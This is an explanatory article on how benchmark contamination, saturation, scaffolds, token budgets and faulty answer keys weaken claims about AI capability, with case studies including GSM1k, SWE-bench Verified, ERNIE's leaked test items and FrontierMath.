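# Benchmark contamination and saturation, and what they mean for claims about AI capability

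## How a benchmark score becomes a claim about capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Benchmarks are also among the indicators that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists for classifying models by systemic risk, and a high-risk classification brings a developer many more obligations (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

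A benchmark score measures how many tasks in one set a model got right. Inferring what the model can or cannot do from that score requires assumptions, which contamination and saturation weaken. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks, answers or hidden tests, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. The ceiling is the highest score an honest solver can reach, which is below 100% when some tasks or answer keys are wrong.

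### Items, marking and leaderboards

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and distinguishes the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that ability, and the rule for marking answers. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the rule awards a point for each item where the answer exactly matches the key. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part.

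Coding benchmarks usually score a model by testing the code it writes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the issue, edits the code, and earns the point if the result passes a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers written in prose.

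Marking rules can push a model's score below what blind guessing would earn. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested Yi-34B-Chat on these questions, and the model averaged 15%. It had put answers in the wrong format, and the marking rule gave no credit for them.

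A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Some leaderboards collect scores that developers report for their own models. For others, a single tester runs every model the same way. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes an update in which the maintainers of SWE-bench did this. Self-reported scores are not necessarily inflated. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the scores the developers had published or endorsed. For GPT-5, OpenAI's figure was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. However, this comparison covered only one benchmark, which is fairly simple to run.

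The models on a leaderboard have normally gone through two stages of training. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's leaderboard covers only models that have been through both stages. Benchmark material can enter at either stage. A web page that lists the questions may end up in the pre-training data by accident. Developers choose post-training tasks deliberately and can choose ones that resemble a benchmark.

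### How much of a score is luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. Another draw would have produced a slightly different score. Suppose the model would answer a share *p* of the whole pool correctly. Each item is then like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The variance of one toss is *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent tosses divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically falls from the true *p*:

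SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In practice, the observed score takes the place of *p*. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right scores 80%, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If a rival model scores 81%, its score also has a standard error of this size. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce a one-point lead. Miller recommends comparing the two models item by item, which is more precise because models tend to fail on the same items and the shared part of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.8 points, which is still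 larger than the lead. At that correlation, a one-point lead would need roughly 6,000 items to reach the 95% level.

The formula assumes that items are independent, which is often false. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

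A standard error reflects only the chance variation in which items were sampled. If leaked answers have raised a score by ten points, adding more leaked items will narrow the confidence interval but leave the score about ten points too high.

### Prompts, tools and token budgets

The same model can also get different scores on the same items, depending on the tester's choice of prompt wording, tools, and token budget (how many words or fragments of words the model may read and write). On coding tasks, the largest influence is the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent and connects it to its tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both of these maximum differences are at least five times the standard error in the worked example.

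Two scores are therefore comparable only if the settings match, and testers have to choose settings that suit their purpose. Using the same plain scaffold for every model makes a ranking fair. But a model's score with that scaffold may be well below what it could achieve with the best software available, which matters when someone wants to claim that the model can't do something.

### Three steps from score to claim

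Salaudeen and colleagues use the International Mathematical Olympiad to show how a claim can go beyond what was measured. If a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, which call for similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, which would also take common sense and adaptability. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the same work, finds similar overreach in the use of GPQA scores to support broad claims about reasoning.

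Three inferences separate a benchmark score from a claim about capability that a policy might rest on. The first is from the score to the model's skill on unseen items of the same kind, the second is from that skill to useful work outside the test, and the third is from that work to a claim that the model can or cannot do something.

An invented example helps to show what can go wrong along the way. An accounting firm wants to know whether a model can check its invoices, so it writes a test of ten short word problems. Each describes an invoice and asks for the amount due. (Ten items are far too few in practice, since the standard error of a score of six out of ten is about 15 points. Take the scores below as free of luck.)

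### From the score to unseen items

A model's benchmark score can be used to predict its score on unseen items of the same kind, meaning items that test the same skill at the same difficulty, whoever writes them. The prediction is sound if the benchmark items are a fair sample and the model has not seen them before. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. One can expect it to answer about the same percentage of other questions from that set.

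Suppose the accounting firm's model also gets six in ten fresh problems right. The firm then posts its test online with the answers, and the page ends up in the data for the model's next round of pre-training. The new version gets all ten problems on the test right but only six of ten new problems, which shows that contamination raised its test score.

New items may fail to expose benchmark-targeted training, which is training on material made to resemble a benchmark without using its actual items. Suppose the developer has never seen the firm's problems but knows that each has three lines, a discount, then tax. It trains the model on thousands of invented invoices of that form. The model scores ten on the test, and ten again on new problems with the same pattern. The score drops to six only when the firm writes problems that apply the tax before the discount, which makes them no harder.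 *Design*, part of a measurement textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the general hazard that a benchmark that ranks typical models reliably may fail badly on a model engineered to maximise its score. Targeted training is hard to separate from real learning, because practice on invented invoices can also teach a model something about invoices.

### From unseen items to useful work

Now suppose the model is good at the word problems and scores ten out of ten on any fresh set, whatever pattern the problems follow. The firm's real invoices arrive as crooked scans with missing lines and disputed charges, and the model gets half of them wrong. The ten test items were unrepresentative because they left out what makes the job hard, even though none of them had leaked and nobody had trained the model to the test.

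Most benchmarks run some risk of using tasks that don't represent the capability they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They also found that 12.3% drew only on datasets that were easy to get, and a further 27.0% did so for some of their items. Choosing items for convenience can introduce a bias that is hard to notice. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a score on them is a poor guide to performance on problems with large numbers. Software has a similar gap, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) indicates ("PRs" are proposed code changes).

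A benchmark's name is little help in judging how far its results generalize. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured separate abilities, rankings should agree more closely within each group than between the two, but they agreed about as closely in both cases. This may be because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, but the result does not support treating a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence about reasoning in particular.

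### From useful work to a claim that a policy can rest on

A presence claim is that a model can do something, and an absence claim is that it cannot, for instance that it cannot help to build a weapon. Safety policy relies heavily on absence claims. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers assess models under their safety frameworks for capabilities named in advance, and use the findings to help decide what to do next. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) will mostly argue from inability, meaning that the system is safe because it stays below certain capability thresholds.

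Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can do at least that much, so the result sets a lower bound on its capability. Contamination weakens this inference, since the model may have reproduced a solution from its training data. A failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right approach. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. They conclude that current methods cannot establish an upper bound on capability.

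Token budgets create the same difficulty. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the point where published tests stop. *More compute, more capability*, from their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete it.

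AISI addresses this by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. A flat curve, such as AISI found on the medical benchmark HealthBench, is better evidence of a limit, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that time limits or caps on the number of turns can also flatten a curve. This position is more hopeful than Barnett and Thiergart's. It is reasonable for a narrow claim about what a model can do with stated tools and a stated budget, but not for a claim about what a determined user might achieve with better tools or a larger budget.

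Even the narrow claim that a model's true success rate is below some threshold takes many trials to support. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test this claim statistically in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* A model that succeeds exactly 1% of the time will fail *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Concluding at the 5% significance level that the true rate is below 1% therefore takes at least 299 trials, even if the model fails all of them. The two researchers applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too little data for the policy claims based on them.

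Saturation and wrong answer keys also introduce errors. On the accounting firm's test, last year's model and this year's both scored ten out of ten without having seen the problems before. On a harder set of invoices, last year's model would get four right and this year's nine, but the firm has no harder set. The scores support the presence claim that both models can do these ten problems, but they don't show whether one model is more capable than the other. Anyone who concludes from the equal scores that the new model can do nothing the old one could not is making an absence claim without evidence.

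Suppose instead that the firm's accountant made a mistake in the answer key for item seven. A model that solves every problem correctly now scores nine out of ten, and a reader who expects a perfect solver to get ten will attribute the lost point to a weakness in the model. A model that scores ten has given the accountant's wrong total for item seven, most likely because the answer key was in its training data.

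## How test material gets into training and what it does to scores

### Routes into the training data

Many benchmarks are on the public web, where developers get much of their training text. The release page for *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), a base model from the Chinese technology company Baidu, lists 33.5 trillion tokens of training data. Developers can't check that much text by hand, so they rely on automatic filters. The usual filter removes documents that share a long run of words with a benchmark item. It catches pages that copy the questions but not pages that reword them.

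Public code repositories are a second route into training. Each item in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that a project's programmers later fixed, and the fix is in the project's public history, so a model can learn the answer without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django item whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not an explicit requirement in the issue. While working on the item, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

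Near-copies of test items are harder to keep out of training data than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They used one model to find passages close in meaning to benchmark items and a language model to judge the closest matches. Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of items from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. Near-copies can appear without anyone leaking the test. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written for their own purposes.

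Near-copies of test items can raise scores even on items that have no copy in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Its score on a similar benchmark did not change, so what it had learned about MuSR's kind of puzzle did not carry over. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, the gains were smaller, at 9 points on the copied items and 7 on the others, but the model's score on a related coding benchmark also rose.

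The remaining route is post-training data, because benchmarks are a convenient source of tasks with checkable answers. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark on which Olmo's developers had reported a score.

Researchers found these copies because they could search the training data. Most developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on test material.

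### Writing a fresh replica: GSM1k

One way to check for contamination is to write new items that match the old ones in difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, which had been public since 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They called the replica GSM1k.

Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality audit, 1,375 problems remained. Large numbers are harder for models, so the team kept only the 1,205 problems that best matched the spread of answer sizes in GSM8K.

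A drop in scores would mean little if the GSM1k problems were harder than those in GSM8K, so the team checked whether they were. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, each did about equally well on both sets.

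The largest drop was 8 points, from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop.

Some of any drop is luck. At 70% accuracy the variance for one item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 items, so by the standard error formula in the previous section, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

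√(0.21/1,319 + 0.21/1,205) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 points. A drop of 8 points is more than four times that, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could easily be chance. The evidence against Phi and Mistral is stronger than any one such result because the drops recurred across each family.

Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided large drops because their developers cleaned the data better, or because they had become good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

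The team tested whether leaked items caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability also tended to drop further, but the Spearman rank correlation was a modest 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.03). Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further training in maths, had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and the team suspected that this had taught it the right reasoning for GSM8K problems without showing it the problems themselves. Llemma's models barely dropped, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K items and they assigned the test text a high probability. The team concluded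 that leakage was probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training problems that resembled GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

A replica therefore measures how far a score overstates performance on new items but doesn't show why. Because GSM1k resembles GSM8K so closely, it can also fail to detect training targeted at the benchmark. A replica is also useful only for a limited time. To test closed models, the team had to send the problems to the developers' own servers, and it held a few back in case the rest leaked.

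### Probing for recall: SWE-bench Verified

A more direct method is to ask the model for material it should never have seen. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024. Then, in February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too.

For each item, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the description, the reference fix and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to draw out details. For some items, all three models reproduced the reference fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the changed lines of code, with their line numbers, when given only an item's ID.

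A questioner who knows the answer may give it away, and OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for this. A larger weakness is that recall under questioning does not show how much of a model's score comes from memory. OpenAI published examples but no estimate of how many points each model had gained. A model that fails to recite a fix may also still have seen it in training.

OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 items, chosen because its earlier model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found that 59.4% of the audited items had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description left out. In one item, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

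Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 items were flawed. An honest solver that failed all of those and passed the other 418 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The 83.6% ceiling is approximate, because a lucky guess at a function name would raise it and flaws among the 362 items that OpenAI did not audit would lower it.

Near such a ceiling, a model can gain few points by writing better code, but it can still gain some by reproducing fixes from its training data. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name `get_annotation`, while an equally skilled model that was not trained on it can match the name only by chance. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. That is a sound reason to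 disregard gains above about 84%, but the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months was below the ceiling and may have been partly real.

### Letting a model run on: ERNIE and Kimi

Some models reproduce test items without being asked. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same style, but Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the benchmark's actual next questions, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, it also reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

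The team ran this test on 20 benchmarks and counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA-Main, a larger set of science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. Because none of this text was in the prompt, a match is usually strong evidence that the item was in the training data. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can work out the other.

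Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from first place to last. The table also shows a milder correction, which leaves out the leaked items and scores each model on the rest. The figures for this correction are calculated from the study's results for each benchmark.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out (approx.) |
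|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 | 78 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84 |

Marking leaked items wrong assumes the model could not have solved any of them without the leak. This lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, which is not a believable estimate of its arithmetic, because it correctly answered about 86% of the items that had not leaked. It also had the highest score of any model tested, 74.6%, on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems in which the test found no complete leaks.

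Undetected leaks bias the results in the opposite direction. The check could miss leaks because the models had limited space to write and a paraphrase did not count as a match. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with stricter tests and its own reference answers. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of those questions, but only 6.1% of items counted as leaked because the answers rarely matched word for word. Leaving out the detected leaks therefore probably still makes ERNIE's score too high. On HumanEval itself, this milder correction leaves only six items, and training data that contained the other 158 probably included at least some of those six.

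Without leakage, ERNIE's average would probably be between 69 and 84. The other three models' averages fall inside that range, so the study discredits ERNIE's lead but doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked items correctly and 50% of the rest, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark. If the leaked items are no easier than the others, leakage added about 9 points to ERNIE's score of 59%.

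Leaks from post-training look different, because an assistant or agent does not normally continue on to the next test question. So Qin and colleagues looked for hidden rules in the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents tasks at a computer's command line and checks the results with tests the agent cannot see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the team prompted Kimi to list its instructions, it gave the vocal ranges that the hidden tests enforce, although the task specifies none.

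Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions, it stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that the increase came from the later training. The counts come from an automatic judge, and a model might guess some rules, such as vocal ranges, from convention. However, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which guessing explains poorly.

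### How much contamination changes scores and rankings

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that contamination barely changed the ranking of 47 public models, although ERNIE's case might suggest that leaderboards are generally unreliable. They compared each model's answers to the original items of four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), with its answers to paraphrases of the same items. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The rankings on the original and paraphrased items were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A second check, on newly written items, confirmed that a model had gained more than its peers in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs.

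These results are compatible with ERNIE's, because leaks distort a ranking only when they raise some models' scores much more than others'. 80% of GSM8K had leaked into ERNIE, compared with at most about 5% for each of its three rivals. Xiao and Cheng saw the same distortion when they added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. One of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K when they switched to paraphrased questions.

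These results are only partly reassuring, because the 47 models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, around 2024, and the method may miss leaks in models that have since had heavy reinforcement learning. The method also cannot detect a gain that all models share. The claim that contamination inflates scores relies on earlier research, which estimated the inflation at between a few points and twenty. Absolute claims, such as that a model solves 90% of grade-school problems, are therefore less secure than claims that one model beats another.

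How much a leak raises scores depends partly on how many times the material appears in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. The gain came entirely from recitation and vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect. These thresholds may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger. Larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest had 344 million parameters, compared with 280 billion for ERNIE.

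Rewording test questions does not always remove the advantage a model gets from leaked test material. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small coding tasks, each with four possible answers, and the right one could be worked out only from an arbitrary fact supplied in training. Singh tested two versions of each model, trained on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks. Having seen the relevant fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by about as much when the task was paraphrased. A memorised fact, such as the function name that a hidden test requires, is useful however the question is worded, whereas a memorised solution may depend on the exact wording. Comparing scores on original and paraphrased items can therefore miss this kind of leak.

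## How benchmarks run out of room, and Epoch AI's replacements

A benchmark can stop being informative even if none of its items leak, because models eventually answer almost all of them correctly. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

### Why scores flatten near the ceiling

Item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams, offers a simple account of the flattening. Epoch AI applies it to AI models with the formula

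score = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *s*(*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and one more unit raises its score only to 98%.

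Chance error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gains do. On a 500-item benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% is nearly eight times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, while a rise from 95% to 98% is 2.6 times. One further unit of capability raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is only 1.6 times the standard error and could easily be luck.

A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two have the same difficulty, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points on Epoch AI's capability scale for WeirdML and only 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but it also saturates sooner.

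### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same formula can place two models on one scale even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, so the harder benchmark is one unit more difficult. Model B has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so it is one unit more capable than A and should score about 88% on the easier benchmark.

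The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks, estimating every capability, difficulty and slope together. The units are arbitrary, with all values relative to the scores Epoch AI set for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

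A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value. The index can therefore track progress after any one benchmark saturates, but only if someone keeps supplying harder benchmarks.

The index also rests on the assumption that a single number can sum up a model's capability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. The overall figure would have misled someone choosing a model for programming.

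The formula also doesn't allow for leaks or faulty items. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overrate their models. An inflated score can also distort other models' index values. If leaked answers had helped model A reach 50% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and B would get too little credit for its 73%. Using many models per benchmark reduces this effect. Faulty items lower scores instead, but the formula assumes that a capable enough model will approach 100%.

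### Whether saturation reflects real progress

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. In their definition of saturation, the top scores must be statistically indistinguishable as well as close to the ceiling. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, they compute

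saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance error. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, which makes the standard error much larger than in Miller's formula. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%. Their method gives a saturation index of 0.85, which is high, but using all 500 items gives 0.02, which is low. When they used the full number of items on their own data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so their comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than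 the finding that nearly half are saturated.

The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so a benchmark that every model fails can count as saturated. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that one model scored 3% on 68 unsolved mathematics problems and four others scored 0%. The formula gives that benchmark an index of 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for such clustering below the ceiling, and they accept that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

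They found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, while expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out leaks as the main cause of saturation or to show that saturation mostly reflects real progress. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

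Keeping test items secret also does little to prevent benchmark-targeted training, because developers need only a good idea of what the items look like. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed test contributes to saturation. They found that 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, which complicates the finding about expert curation.

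Some saturation clearly reflects progress, as GSM1k showed for the leading models' high scores on GSM8K. But showing this required writing new questions for that one benchmark, and counting saturated benchmarks can't show whether the high scores on them reflect progress too.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

Experts wrote FrontierMath and most of its problems are private, so it has both of the features that Akhtar and colleagues examined. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark for Epoch AI that November in *FrontierMath*. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed hundreds of original problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and the chance of guessing it correctly is below 1%. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems,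 even though they could run Python code and test their ideas. By comparison, the top models of the time scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH.

OpenAI funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's conflict-of-interest statement, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. It has the statements of all 300 and the solutions to 250. Epoch AI chose the other 50 at random and withheld their solutions for testing.

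Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Critics objected that OpenAI could have trained on problems its rivals had never seen, and some contributing mathematicians said they had not known about the arrangement. Besiroglu replied that Epoch AI should have been more open and that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. He also said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems.

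Outsiders can't verify that promise, and the 50 withheld solutions are only a weak test of it. If a model solves about half the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of about 8 points, so only a gap of about 15 points or more would be statistically significant. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 11% when Epoch AI ran it, while OpenAI had published one result of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. A better scaffold or more computing power could explain the higher result, so it is not evidence of training on the problems.

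### What FrontierMath's faulty problems hid

By October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath's main set, Tiers 1–3, had reached 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled more than 120 runs by various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% with further runs. Allowing 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for models at the time.

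The allowance for faulty problems was much too small. At launch, second reviewers had found errors in about 1 in 20 of the problems they sampled. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* stated that most of the flags were probably valid. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed. That left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the research-level set.

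Because of these faults, scores understated the models' capability. If a third of the 290 private problems had no obtainable right answer, only about 193 were sound. Models had solved 165 problems by October 2025, about 85% of that number. This figure is probably somewhat too high, since a model can sometimes match a faulty answer key. Even so, the estimated limit of 70% was close to the benchmark's ceiling of about 67%, so it was weak evidence of the models' limits.

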